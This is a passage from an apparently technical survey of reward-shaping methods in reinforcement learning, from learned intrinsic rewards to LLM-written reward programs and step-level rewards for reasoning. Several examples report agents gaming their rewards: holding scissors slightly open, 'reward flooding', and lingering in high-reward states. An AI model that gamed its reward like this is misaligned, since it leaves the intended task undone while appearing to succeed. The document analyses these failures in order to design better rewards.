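Here A is the derivative of Δ with respect to η, and H is its derivative with respect to θ. Multiplying by the task gradient at θ* gives the outer gradient. This is an implicit gradient because it depends only on the learner's final parameters θ*, not on the updates that produced them.

The bandit learner does not converge because θ keeps growing. Suppose we subtract a penalty of 0.05θ² from its objective. Its update direction is then p(1 − p)(1 + η) − 0.1θ. When η = 0, this is zero at θ = 1.50, where p is 0.82. At that point A is 0.150 and H is −0.195, so dθ*/dη is 0.77 and the outer gradient is 0.150 × 0.77 = 0.115. A single update from the same point, with a step size of 1, would give an outer gradient of only 0.150 × 0.150 = 0.022.

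For a neural network, H is far too large to invert. BARFI uses the Neumann series, which replaces −H⁻¹ with

1 + (1 + H) + (1 + H)² + …

The first term alone gives the one-update answer of 0.022. Each further term adds the effect of one more update, so five terms give 0.076 and ten give 0.102. BARFI never stores H, so its memory and computation grow only linearly with the number of parameters. A variant that differentiates through a record of all the updates needs more memory for each additional update.

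The outer loop also learns the learner's discount factor, with a small penalty on high values. A learner with a low discount factor can do well only if the next few rewards indicate the right action, so the penalty favours rewards with a short reward horizon. ExpRD scores informativeness over a few steps for the same reason.

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with supplied rewards of varying quality. In CartPole, the supplied reward favoured the actions of either a good policy or a very poor one. In MountainCar, it favoured either the actions of a known good policy or high speed. The table gives average performance under the task reward.

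| Method | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Supplied reward simply added | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Supplied reward as a potential | 8.98 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

BARFI performs slightly worse than simply adding the advice to the reward when the advice is good, but far better when it is bad. This makes it a good choice for a designer who cannot tell whether the advice is good.

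The result in the last row arises because Gupta and colleagues used a potential that depends on the action as well as the state, so it doesn't show a defect in ordinary potential-based shaping. With their potential, the shaping rewards over the rest of an episode add up to minus the potential of the action just taken. Good advice gives good actions a high potential, so the learner loses return by following it, and bad advice has the opposite effect. With a potential that depends only on the state, the sum is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action.

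Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged when the learner uses complete returns, as REINFORCE does, and that it can make the gradient noisier. A good potential can instead reduce the noise, since subtracting an estimate of the state's value from the return is a standard way to do so.

In a grid world, reaching the goal earned a reward of 100 and entering the centre earned a bonus of 50, so three visits to the centre were worth more than finishing. BARFI learned a negative weight for the bonus in the centre and reached the goal. On HalfCheetah, the task was to move forward, and the supplied reward was the usual penalty on torque. All methods learned with the normal penalty, but when it was four times as large, only BARFI and its variant that uses more memory made progress on average over 15 runs.

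### Rewards that last a lifetime

LIRPG, BiPaRS and BARFI learn a reward for one agent in one task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) learn a reward that can be passed on to new agents. Each "lifetime" lasts for many episodes and starts with a randomly initialised policy and a task drawn from a distribution. The learned reward carries over from one lifetime to the next. The learner trains only on this intrinsic reward, and the outer loop adjusts it to increase the task return over the whole lifetime.

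A recurrent neural network computes the reward from everything that has happened in the lifetime so far. Differentiating through thousands of updates would be infeasible, so the outer gradient covers only a limited number of them. A second network estimates the task return for the rest of the lifetime.

Their Random ABC task shows why the longer view matters. A grid contains three objects whose values are drawn uniformly and stay fixed for a lifetime. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the agent collects one object per episode. On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an outer loop that counts only the current episode would send every agent to C. But an agent that tries both and then keeps to the better one averages 0.40 per episode from then on. Trying A loses 0.25 on average in one episode, and the gain of 0.15 per episode makes up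 for that within two further episodes.

The learned reward sent new agents first to A and C and then to whichever was worth more, and it discouraged them from visiting B. In another task, the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the reward for the agent's current habit turned negative, which made its behaviour more varied and helped it adapt. The reward could change ahead of the swap only because the swap came at the same time in every lifetime.

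In a third task, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open a box. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open one, whereas those trained on the learned reward explored nearly optimally. When Zheng and colleagues removed the agent's history from the learned reward's inputs, performance fell sharply. These results are averages over 30 runs, but all the tasks are small grid worlds.

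A policy can be passed on to new agents instead of a reward. RL², which trains a policy with memory over whole lifetimes, did better than the learned reward when nothing about the agent changed, because a new agent did not have to start from random behaviour. The learned reward coped better with changes to the agent. It still worked when Zheng and colleagues reversed the movement actions or added diagonal moves, because it depended on where the agent ended up, not on which action took it there. The transferred policies did poorly with reversed actions. The reward also helped Q-learning agents, though it was learned with policy-gradient agents.

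### What the gradient needs

That last result matters because a Q-learner that acts greedily is hard to differentiate. A small change in its reward has no effect on its behaviour until one action's estimated value overtakes another's, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient-based design needs a learner whose action probabilities change smoothly and whose parameters and update rule the designer can see. A human pupil or a closed commercial system therefore can't be the learner during design, but a designer can train the reward with a suitable learner and then test it on another kind.

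The outer gradient also needs some task reward. If every episode in a batch has a task return of zero, the estimated gradient is zero regardless of the intrinsic reward. In the 20-cell corridor where every wrong move sends the agent back to the start, LIRPG would learn nothing during the roughly two million steps before the first exit. The MuJoCo tests delayed the reward by only 20 steps, so they do not show how the method performs on such a task. ExploRS, Devidze's method for agents without a teacher, is one remedy.

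While the task gives no reward, a supplied shaping reward can guide the learner, but the outer loop cannot correct that shaping reward. If a bonus keeps the learner away from the goal from the start, BiPaRS and BARFI get no evidence that the bonus is harmful. In the cartpole tests with bad advice, the pole soon fell, which gave the outer loop the evidence it needed.

None of these methods guarantees policy invariance. Even when the allowed rewards include the plain task reward, gradient steps may converge to a worse reward. Two-level shaping, which Bahrpeyma counts as one of twelve families of adaptive reward methods, also changes its rewards throughout training, so the guarantee for fixed potentials does not apply.

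A designer could restore part of the guarantee by letting η set the values of a potential. This would not work with a learner that uses complete returns, because, by the result of Gupta and colleagues, the potential would not affect its expected update and the outer gradient would average zero. The learner would have to use rewards from only a few steps and estimate the rest of the return with its own value function. Fading out the learned reward towards the end of training is a simpler precaution that works with any of these learners.

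## Learning shaping rewards from the agent's own experience

Some methods build the shaping reward from the learner's past episodes and their task returns. They don't require a learner whose update the designer can differentiate, as LIRPG does, or a teacher who has solved the task, as ExpAdaRD does.

### Ranking past episodes

Self-supervised online reward shaping (SORS), which Memarian and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses only the order of past episodes. It alternates between training the learner on a learned reward and refitting that reward. To refit it, SORS takes pairs of past episodes and checks which had the higher task return. The learned reward gives a number to every step, and these numbers add up to G₁ for the better episode and G₂ for the worse one. The loss for the pair is

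−log [e^(G₁) / (e^(G₁) + e^(G₂))].

The loss is 0.69 if the two episodes have equal total learned reward and falls to 0.13 if the better episode's total is 2 higher. Training lowers the loss by raising the learned reward of steps in the better episode and reducing that of steps in the worse one.

Suppose one episode in the corridor goes straight from A to the exit and another turns back once from C. The second episode contains two extra moves, "left" in C and a second "right" in B. The total reward doesn't show which move wasted time, so comparing these two episodes lowers the reward for both moves by the same amount, although moving right in B is correct.

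*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) restates a theorem that supports using only the order. If two reward functions rank every pair of trajectories the same way and actions have no random effects, the two functions have the same optimal policies. SORS therefore trains on the learned reward alone. Abboud and Gal report that it collected more reward than soft actor-critic throughout training on a set of tasks with sparse rewards.

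The condition about randomness matters because a learned reward can rank outcomes correctly and still favor the wrong action when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action always returns 4, and a gamble returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average, 5 against 4. A learned reward that changes the 4 to 9 and keeps the 10 and 0 preserves the order of the outcomes, but the safe action now has the higher average, 9 against 5.

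A reward can also preserve the order without being informative. For example, a reward of −1 for every step ranks all completed walks through the corridor correctly, since shorter walks have higher task returns, but it gives no immediate guidance because it is the same for "left" and "right" in every cell. In practice, a model fitted to many pairs may be more informative, but the loss does not require it to be.

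Devidze points out that SORS also ignores the size of the difference in return. It ranks an episode that found a reward of 0.01 above one that found none just as strongly as it would an episode that found a reward of 1. SORS also cannot rank episodes while they all return zero.

### Estimating how often a state leads to success

*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Vo and colleagues, 2024) introduces SASR, a method that rewards each state according to how often it has appeared in successful episodes. SASR counts a state's appearances in successful episodes, S, and in failed ones, F. It draws a number from a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, rescales it to a chosen range, and adds a multiple of it to the task reward.

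A state with 3 successes and 7 failures has the distribution Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.13. With 30 successes and 70 failures, the mean would be 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the reward varies less as evidence accumulates. A state the agent has never visited has the distribution Beta(1, 1), which is uniform between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5. Its sampled reward has a two-in-three chance of being higher than that of the state with 3 successes and 7 failures, which encourages the agent to explore.

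In continuous tasks an agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so SASR also counts nearby states, giving less weight to those further away. It speeds up this counting with random Fourier features, which replace the distance calculation with a product of two short vectors. The method trains no extra neural network. Ma and colleagues report that, on tasks with very sparse rewards, it needed less experience and converged more stably than the methods they compared it with.

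Anyone implementing SASR should check how it scales the counts, because the paper's formula includes a scaling step that its pseudocode leaves out. The formula divides each count by the number of stored states of that kind and multiplies it by the number of all states observed. If 1% of the states come from successes, each success then weighs 99 times as much as a failure, and the state with 3 successes and 7 failures gets an estimated success rate of about 98%.

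The shaping reward isn't potential-based, so an agent can keep collecting it by lingering in promising states. Suppose the corridor's discount factor is 0.99 and SASR adds the success rate itself. If cells B and C both have a rate p, moving between them forever gives a return of 100p, while leaving from C gives 10 + p. Lingering is therefore better whenever p is above about 0.10. Episodes that time out count as failures, so p eventually falls, but a cell with 100 recorded successes needs about 900 recorded failures before leaving is best again. Rescaling the rate to lie between −1 and 0 removes the incentive to linger, but it can encourage the agent to fail early in tasks where failure ends the episode.

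### ExploRS: a learned reward with an exploration bonus

Success rates and rankings are of little use before the first success. ExploRS, which Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla published in 2022, adds a second source of guidance for that period. If the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, its designed reward is

R(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + B(s′),

where R is the task reward, R_φ is a learned intrinsic reward with adjustable numbers φ, and B is a bonus for rarely visited states. After n visits, the bonus is λ / √((λ/B_max)² + n). With both constants set to 1, as in the chain and room experiments, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.71 after one visit and 0.1 after 99.

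The learned part starts from the same two-level problem as LIRPG, but Devidze works out the gradient for the same simple learner as in ExpAdaRD. The policy's derivative then drops out. For each step in the stored episodes, φ changes in proportion to

π(a|s) × [G − V(s)] × ∇_φ[R_φ(s, a) − average R_φ in s],

where G is the task return from that step onwards, V(s) is a learned estimate of the return the current policy usually gets from s, and the average is over the policy's own actions. This requires only past episodes and action probabilities, so it also works with Q-learning. For a learner of a different kind, however, it is a rule of thumb and not the true gradient.

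Suppose a learner moving at random in the corridor goes right from B and then straight out. Its return from B is 9, which is 3.76 above its usual 5.24. The change is 0.5 × 3.76 = 1.88, which the last factor splits into +0.94 for "right" in B and −0.94 for "left". At a learning rate of 0.01, the reward for "right" rises by 0.0094 and the reward for "left" falls by the same amount, so the immediate rewards in B now favour moving towards the exit.

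Training alternates as follows:

1. The learner plays an episode, and the visit counts behind the bonus rise at every step.
2. After every second episode, the learner updates its policy on the sum of all three rewards, using the last five episodes.
3. After every fifth episode, ExploRS updates φ and V from the last ten episodes.

#### The theorem, and an error in it

Devidze compares four versions of a simplified learner on a chain. The agent starts with n₁ cells to its right and n₂ empty cells to its left. The last step to the right gives a reward of 1, and leaving at either end restarts the episode. The table gives the number of steps each version needs to learn the best policy when n₁ is 20 and n₂ is 40. The last column replaces the two exponential bounds with an exact calculation for an agent that moves at random until it has a signal to follow.

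| Version | Theorem | With 20 and 40 cells | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | At least 2^(n₁ − 1) | 524,288 | 11,690 |
| Learned reward only | At least 2^(n₁ − 1) | 524,288 | 1,221 |
| Bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 | – |
| Both | At most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | 62 | – |

The exponential bounds are wrong because the proof counts only one path of each length to the goal, but there are many. A random walk leaves this chain on the right in about two thirds of episodes. The bounds would be more accurate if every wrong move sent the agent back to the start.

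The combination still performs much better, and the proof shows why. The bonus makes the agent walk to one end and then the other, so it finds the goal within 62 steps. The learned reward then spreads the goal's value along the whole path at once. Without it, the value would spread back only one cell per success and take 20 rounds to cover the path.

But the simplified learner has advantages over ExploRS. It has a model of where each action leads, and it turns one successful episode directly into a potential instead of taking small gradient steps. It also updates its learned reward only after receiving the full reward of 1, so the theorem doesn't cover small misleading rewards.

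#### Chains, rooms and keys, with and without distractors

Devidze's experiments do include misleading rewards. The chain has the same 20 and 40 cells, but episodes last 40 steps, 5% of moves go the wrong way, and the agent can stay at the goal and collect a reward of 1 per step. In one version, a distractor 15 cells to the left gives a reward of 0.01. An agent moving at random collects the distractor's reward in about one episode in 60, but reaches the goal in only about one in a thousand. Going straight to the distractor and stepping back and forth yields a total reward of about 0.13 per episode, compared with 20 for going straight to the goal.

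| Task | Distractor, in one of two versions | Learners | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.01 in a cell to the left | REINFORCE and Q-learning, with tables | 20 |
| Four rooms | 0.01 in a cell of the bottom-left room | REINFORCE, with a table | 20 |
| Line with ten keys, one of them correct | 0.01 at the goal without the correct key | REINFORCE, with a neural network | 30 |

Devidze compared ExploRS with the task reward alone, each of its two parts alone, and versions of SORS and LIRPG (LIRPG only with REINFORCE). ExploRS did best on the chain with both learners, with and without a distractor, and on both versions of the line. The room results also favoured it. On the chain with the distractor, SORS, LIRPG and the learned reward alone could fail or settle on a suboptimal policy. On the line with distractors, all three did worse than the task reward alone, presumably because the agents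 found the small reward first and the shaping strengthened it.

The line also tests the bonus. A wrong pick gives the agent one of nine useless keys at random, and each key adds a new set of states to visit. With the bonus alone, the agent therefore visits many states that don't help it reach the goal.

These results are better evidence about combining the two parts than about rival systems, because Devidze's SORS kept the task reward, unlike the original, and the LIRPG version was ExploRS's own learned reward adapted to look further ahead. The thesis reports learning curves but no speed-up figures. For the Q-learner, Devidze limited the learned reward to between −0.01 and 0.01, which keeps it small compared with the goal's reward of 1. Devidze lists larger tasks and a more principled way of combining the two parts as future work.

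### A second agent that decides where to add reward

ExploRS uses a formula to turn experience into reward. ReLara, another 2024 system by some of the same researchers, uses a second learning agent instead. Ma and colleagues describe it as a collaboration in which this reward agent generates rewards to guide the agent that acts.

ROSA, which Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, also lets the second agent choose the states in which to add shaping rewards. The first agent, the "Controller", acts in the task while the second, the "Shaper", watches. In each state, the Shaper decides whether to switch shaping on and, if so, picks a number that serves as a potential. The Shaper maximizes the Controller's designed return, minus a penalty each time it switches shaping on, plus a bonus when the Controller reaches an unfamiliar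 state. Because this bonus goes to the Shaper, the Controller should seek out unfamiliar states only if the Shaper gains by sending it there.

Suppose the Shaper picks 0, 2, 3 and 0 on successive steps, with a discount of 0.9. The Controller receives 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, then 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, then 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3. Their discounted sum is 1.8 + 0.63 − 2.43 = 0, as in ordinary potential-based shaping. If shaping stopped one step early, the Controller would keep a discounted total of 2.43.

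#### What the convergence claim requires

Mguni and colleagues claim that ROSA preserves the task's optimal policy, that the two agents converge, and that after enough updates the Controller does at least as well as it would without a Shaper. The first claim depends on the Shaper's number being zero whenever shaping starts or stops. They call this easy to ensure, but their pseudocode has no step that does it. Two choices in the listed settings also each prevent exact cancellation: the discount is 0.95 in the shaping reward but 0.99 for the Controller, and both rewards are standardised and clipped.

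The convergence proof covers a variant of Q-learning that stores values in a table or estimates them as a weighted sum of fixed features, but the experiments used PPO with neural networks for all three policies (acting, switching and choosing the number). The proof assumes a finite number of switches and a novelty bonus that eventually reaches zero. The argument that the Shaper's best policy is also best for the task assumes that the total switching cost is constant, although the Shaper chooses how often to switch.

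Even if all of this held, the theorem would not show that ROSA speeds up learning, because it sets no limit on how many updates are needed. Once the Controller has found the best policy, shaping cannot raise its return, but the Shaper is still penalized for it, so the Shaper does best by adding nothing. Any benefit from ROSA must therefore come before convergence, and the evidence for that benefit is experimental.

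#### Mazes and video games

In one maze, an exit with a reward of 0.5 was easier to reach than another with a reward of 1. The Shaper placed its rewards along the path to the better exit, and the Controller later visited that exit more often and the poorer one less. Another maze had a large empty region. Random network distillation (RND), which rewards states whose features a network predicts badly, drew the agent into that region, while ROSA learned to ignore it.

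On four harder tasks with sparse rewards, ROSA clearly beat the best competitor on cartpole and the Atari game Gravitar and roughly matched it on Solaris and Super Mario. When Mguni and colleagues removed the Shaper's novelty bonus, ROSA still beat plain PPO on a 25-by-25 grid, though it did better with a stronger bonus. When they removed the switch, the Shaper had to set a reward in every state, and the agent needed almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5 in the two-exit maze.

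With ROSA, the designer no longer writes the shaping reward but must still tune the switching cost for each task to make the Shaper useful. On the grid, ROSA worked well only for switching costs between about 0.01 and 0.1.

### Several agents learning at once

Abboud and Gal extend SORS to groups of agents. Their system, ARMS, ranks episodes by the sparse task reward and fits one reward model for all agents. Each agent applies the model to its own observations. With several learners, an agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the usual aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

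Their theorem fixes the policies of all agents but one, which leaves a single-agent task. By the SORS theorem, a learned reward that ranks that agent's trajectories correctly then leaves its best responses unchanged. If this holds for every agent, the Nash equilibria are the same as before. But the SORS theorem requires that actions have no random effects, and a partner that randomises makes those effects random. Suppose the earlier gamble yields 10 when a partner gives way and 0 otherwise. If the partner gives way half the time, a reward that ranks trajectories correctly can again reverse the agent's choice. The result therefore holds for equilibria in which the agents don't randomise, provided the ranking covers every possible trajectory.

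Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a grid where agents had to find their way past one another with only a local view. Using two multi-agent versions of PPO, they compared ARMS against potential-based shaping and against no shaping. ARMS needed less experience than either as they added agents and made rewards rarer, and it carried over to new grids. They also found a failure specific to groups of agents. When agents explored too little, they began to move back and forth, the reward model learned from those episodes, and its rewards reinforced the cycle. More exploration reduced the problem.

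### When the reward selects its own evidence

In all these methods, the learned reward influences which episodes the agent plays next, and those episodes in turn shape the reward, so the effects of early luck can last. Suppose two routes lead to a goal, and X works 50% of the time and Y 80%. The agent tries each once. With probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, X succeeds and Y fails. SASR's mean reward is then 0.67 on X and 0.33 on Y. If the agent mostly follows the higher reward, the mean on X settles near 0.5, while the mean on Y stays at 0.33 because the agent is no longer trying Y.

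Drawing the rewards at random helps less than it seems to. Thompson sampling, the method that inspired SASR, acts on each draw, so even a poor option sometimes gets tried. SASR makes a new draw each time the learner trains on a stored step, so over many updates the learner mostly responds to the average of the draws.

The bonus in ExploRS counters this trap more directly. After 99 visits to X and one to Y, the bonus is 0.10 on X and 0.71 on Y. This difference of 0.61 exceeds X's 0.17 lead in success rate, so the agent returns to Y. But the bonus shrinks with every visit. If the agent is still going to a distractor once the bonus is small, the last ten episodes will all have about the same return, and V will predict it well. The term G − V(s) is then close to zero, and the learned reward stops changing even if it is wrong.

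In a task with distractors, a designer can watch for this by recording the variety of the stored episodes as well as their returns. The designer could also run some episodes with a separate policy trained only on the task reward, to collect data that the learned reward did not influence. This requires extra experience, and it helps only if the separate policy sometimes reaches states that the main policy no longer visits.

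## Using language models to write rewards and to reward their reasoning steps

A reward that an agent learns from its own episodes can reflect only what happened in those episodes. A language model can add outside knowledge, because its training text describes how doors, keys and hands work. Some designers have the model write the whole reward, while others use it only to estimate how close the agent is to the goal. Reinforcement learning can also train language models themselves to reason. The reward then often comes only with the final answer, and researchers disagree about whether to reward the reasoning steps before it.

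### Eureka's search through reward programs

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, propose the changes in an evolutionary search:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any reward code.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward programs. Each returns a total reward and its separate components, such as one for turning an object and one for keeping the fingers near it.
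3. The system trains an agent on each program that runs, and measures its fitness, for example its success rate.
4. The system takes the best program and lists the values of its components, and its fitness, at several points in training.
5. GPT-4 receives this program and these figures and writes 16 new versions. It can change a number, replace a formula or add a component.

Ma and colleagues used five rounds and repeated the search five times, for up to 400 programs per task. The figures from step 4 matter because fitness alone doesn't show which component failed. When GPT-4 received only the fitness, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs did better than one round of 32.

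Eureka reported in 2023 that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% probably includes ties, because the detailed results list 24 tasks, also 83% of 29, on which Eureka matched or beat the experts. The training settings suited the expert rewards, but Eureka could try hundreds of reward programs against a single expert reward. The final scores came from five new training runs per reward, which removes some of the luck in picking the best of many.

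Eureka replaces the task reward with generated programs during training and uses the measure of success only to rank them. The invariance theorem for potential-based shaping therefore doesn't apply. A program can have high fitness with one learner even if the policy that maximizes its reward never completes the task.

Someone also has to supply the fitness measure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka cannot define good performance by itself. One of Eureka's own experiments illustrates this limitation: with a person's written comments in place of the automatic figures, a simulated humanoid ran slightly slower than with the best automatic reward, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred its gait.

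### Text2Reward and later systems

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied on better instructions and human comments instead of a large search. GPT-4 received a compact description of the environment as Python classes, a list of useful functions and, in one version, an expert reward for a similar task. Running each generated program and returning any error messages to GPT-4 reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

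On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards were about as good as expert-written ones or better. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of human feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 started from an expert example. Without the example, feedback helped less. Simulated robots also learned six new movements, such as a back flip, from Text2Reward's rewards, with success rates of 94% to 100%, though the researchers judged success themselves by watching videos.

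Later systems mostly changed the search for reward programs. *RF-Agent* (2026) treats reward design as a tree search, in which each new program extends an earlier one and the system balances promising branches against little-tried ones. *RDA* (2026) has the model examine images of the agent's behaviour, because the mean, minimum and maximum of a reward component may not show what went wrong. *R^2E* (2026) has the model play several specialised roles in parallel, instead of generating every candidate the same way.

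*RF-Agent* compares its method with Eureka using equal numbers of candidate rewards, and *RDA* compares its own with Eureka using the same model, GPT-5, and equal training budgets. Both comparisons are fairer than one against a single expert reward, but each paper is evaluating its own method.

### When one attempt is worse than no shaping

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested rewards written by Claude Haiku 4.5 on nine grid tasks and four simulated robots. Agents trained with a reward generated in a single attempt could do worse than agents trained without shaping. In a small grid with lava, agents succeeded 38.2% of the time with the generated reward and 64.4% without shaping. In a small room with a locked door, the figures were 85.3% and 99.8%. These are averages over ten runs, and the results varied widely between runs.

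Two kinds of error were common. In what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, the agent can accumulate shaping rewards without completing the task. In the other, the model gets the environment's interface wrong, such as what an action or data field means.

Their remedy is to train briefly, check for signs of trouble and ask the model for a revision. If the average designed reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the system warns the model about reward flooding. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. With up to three revisions, the success rate in a larger room with a locked door reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without shaping. In a harder task with a key and a corridor, it reached 86.7%, up from 31.2% with a single attempt.

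This gain can't be attributed to the revisions alone, because the model also received better instructions in that condition. In a further test, single attempts were given the same interface description and list of common mistakes. Across two tasks and three models (Haiku 4.5, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), none of the six comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit from revision after correction for multiple testing. A small population search with four model calls and the same training budget was also competitive.

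A designer should therefore start with a precise interface description and a list of known mistakes, and then try several programs. In the larger room with a locked door, differences between the generated programs accounted for about 96% of the variation in results (uncertainty range 66% to 100%), so one program's failure there is weak evidence about whether the next will work. On the simulated robots, noise in training mattered more, and revising the reward helped less.

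### Errors in readable code

A generated reward can contain a component that sounds relevant to the task but does not help the agent complete it. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) write that training may then collapse, or the agent may collect the extra reward without doing the task. A search such as Eureka's can discard some of these rewards after testing them. But Yang and colleagues argue that language models are poor at working out which component caused a failure, and that this often makes the search less effective.

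In two of their examples, a reward component that sounds reasonable caused problems. In one, two robot hands had to open a pair of scissors. The reward included a component for the scissors being open, and the agent held them slightly open to keep collecting it. In the other, the hands had to lift a pot, and a component for lifting speed made the training signal so noisy that learning collapsed.

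Their own method tries to remove such components in advance. It uses many earlier training runs to estimate which physical quantities affect success, and gives the language model the resulting causal graph. The model can then write a reward without testing it on the new task. This moves much of the work to the earlier runs, so the method is worthwhile only if the designer has many similar tasks.

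Generated programs are readable in the sense that they are short and have named parts, but the names can mislead. An example program in the *Eureka* paper subtracts an "angular velocity penalty" when an object spins faster than a threshold of 0.5. The penalty is

0.2 × e^(−5(speed − 0.5)),

which gets smaller as the speed increases. At a speed of 0.6 it is 0.12, and at 1.5 it is about 0.001. The program therefore penalises slightly fast spinning about 90 times as much as very fast spinning. The reward may still work, since the task is to rotate the object, but someone who read only the names would expect the opposite.

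An omission in a reward program is harder to spot than a wrong formula. Xie and colleagues read their generated code to find out why one reward for opening a door trained agents better than the expert's. It had omitted the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door, so the agents learned faster partly because they had less to learn. Readable code helped the researchers find the omission, but they also had the expert's reward for comparison. Without an expert reward, a designer has to compare the program with the task description line by line and then watch the trained agent.

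### Asking only for a potential

A designer can limit the damage from such errors by using the model's judgement only as a potential. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) asked language models for a plan and rewarded agents for following it. They compared plans made of individual moves, such as "turn left", with plans made of subgoals, such as "pick up the key". For subgoal plans, the potential is the number of subgoals the agent has achieved.

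The models were poor at planning individual moves. Four models were each tried on three small grids, and only two of the twelve combinations produced a valid plan. A checking program that rejected impossible moves helped, but even with it, only one of the four models solved the locked-door task. Models sometimes used up their attempts on moves that were possible but useless.

Subgoals were easier, and even a partial plan with one correct subgoal sped up Q-learning in all three of the larger tasks, though a complete plan helped much more. Partial plans of individual moves did not help. Checking subgoals step by step could even reduce quality. In a household task, Claude Haiku found every subgoal when it wrote the whole plan at once, but fewer than half when it wrote one step at a time with a checker.

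Bhambri and colleagues leave the discount factor out of their formula for subgoals, so the usual proof of invariance applies to it only in undiscounted tasks. Anyone who reuses the method should restore the factor and set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) replaces the plan with image comparisons. A vision-language model compares two images from the agent's past experience and selects the one closer to the goal. A second, smaller network learns a score from these choices, using the same kind of pairwise loss as SORS. The potential is this score rescaled to between 0 and 0.9, except in terminal states, where it is zero. After each update, the method recomputes the shaping rewards of all steps in the replay buffer so that they don't mix old and new potentials.

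They compared this with an existing method, RL-VLM-F, which uses the learned score directly as a reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the task reward to that score. The table covers five simulated robot tasks, with five training runs per method.

| Task | Correct choices by the model | Score as a potential | Score as a direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Helps | Interferes with learning |
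| Open a window | 54.7% | Helps | Helps |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Helps | Helps |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Helps | Interferes with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Helps | Interferes with learning |

A designer can't tell whether a direct reward is safe just by checking how accurate the model's choices are. The direct reward interfered with the burner task, where 70% of the choices were correct, but helped with the window task, where 55% were.

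In two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the model did no better than always choosing the image in the same position, though the potential still helped slightly. Accuracy was low partly because in four of the tasks the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of which image came second.

Some of the benefit may not come from the model's knowledge. Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with an artificial judge of fixed accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Even when the judge's choices were all wrong, the agents eventually did better than with the task reward alone, perhaps because the changing potential made them explore. To measure what the model contributes, a designer should compare its potential with one trained on random choices.

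### Why a final-answer reward is sparse

A language model writes its answer to a mathematics problem as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. In a common training set-up, a program checks the final result and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If the average is 0.2, a right answer gets a credit of 0.8 before rescaling. Every token in that answer gets the same credit, including those in any mistaken step.

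If all answers in a group are wrong, their credits are all zero. This happens in 17% of groups of eight when the model solves the problem 20% of the time, and in 92% when it solves the problem 1% of the time.

Suppose a model answers a problem in four steps and has a 0.2 chance of getting it right before it starts. Step 1 restates the problem and leaves the chance at 0.2. Step 2 introduces a useful substitution and raises it to 0.5. Step 3 is a detour that lowers it to 0.4, and step 4 raises it to 0.9. The final answer is right. The table compares four ways of rewarding the steps.

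| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Final answer only | Split by attention | Progress | Progress, best of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

### Three ways to reward the steps

The column "split by attention" follows *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The method starts from a reward model, a network that scores a whole answer, and divides the score among the tokens according to the network's attention to each. This needs almost no extra computation, and the rewards still add up to the original score, so it does not change which complete answer scores best. But attention shows how much a token influenced the score, not whether it helped. In the table, where the attention shares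 are made up for illustration, step 3 gets a positive reward although it made success less likely.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success, so the detour gets a negative reward. They measure this chance with a separate policy, the "prover", that tries to finish the answer from that point. If the prover were the learner itself, the extra rewards would on average only enlarge the ordinary update, like the learned reward in the two-armed bandit. A very strong prover would not help either, because it could recover from almost any mistake.

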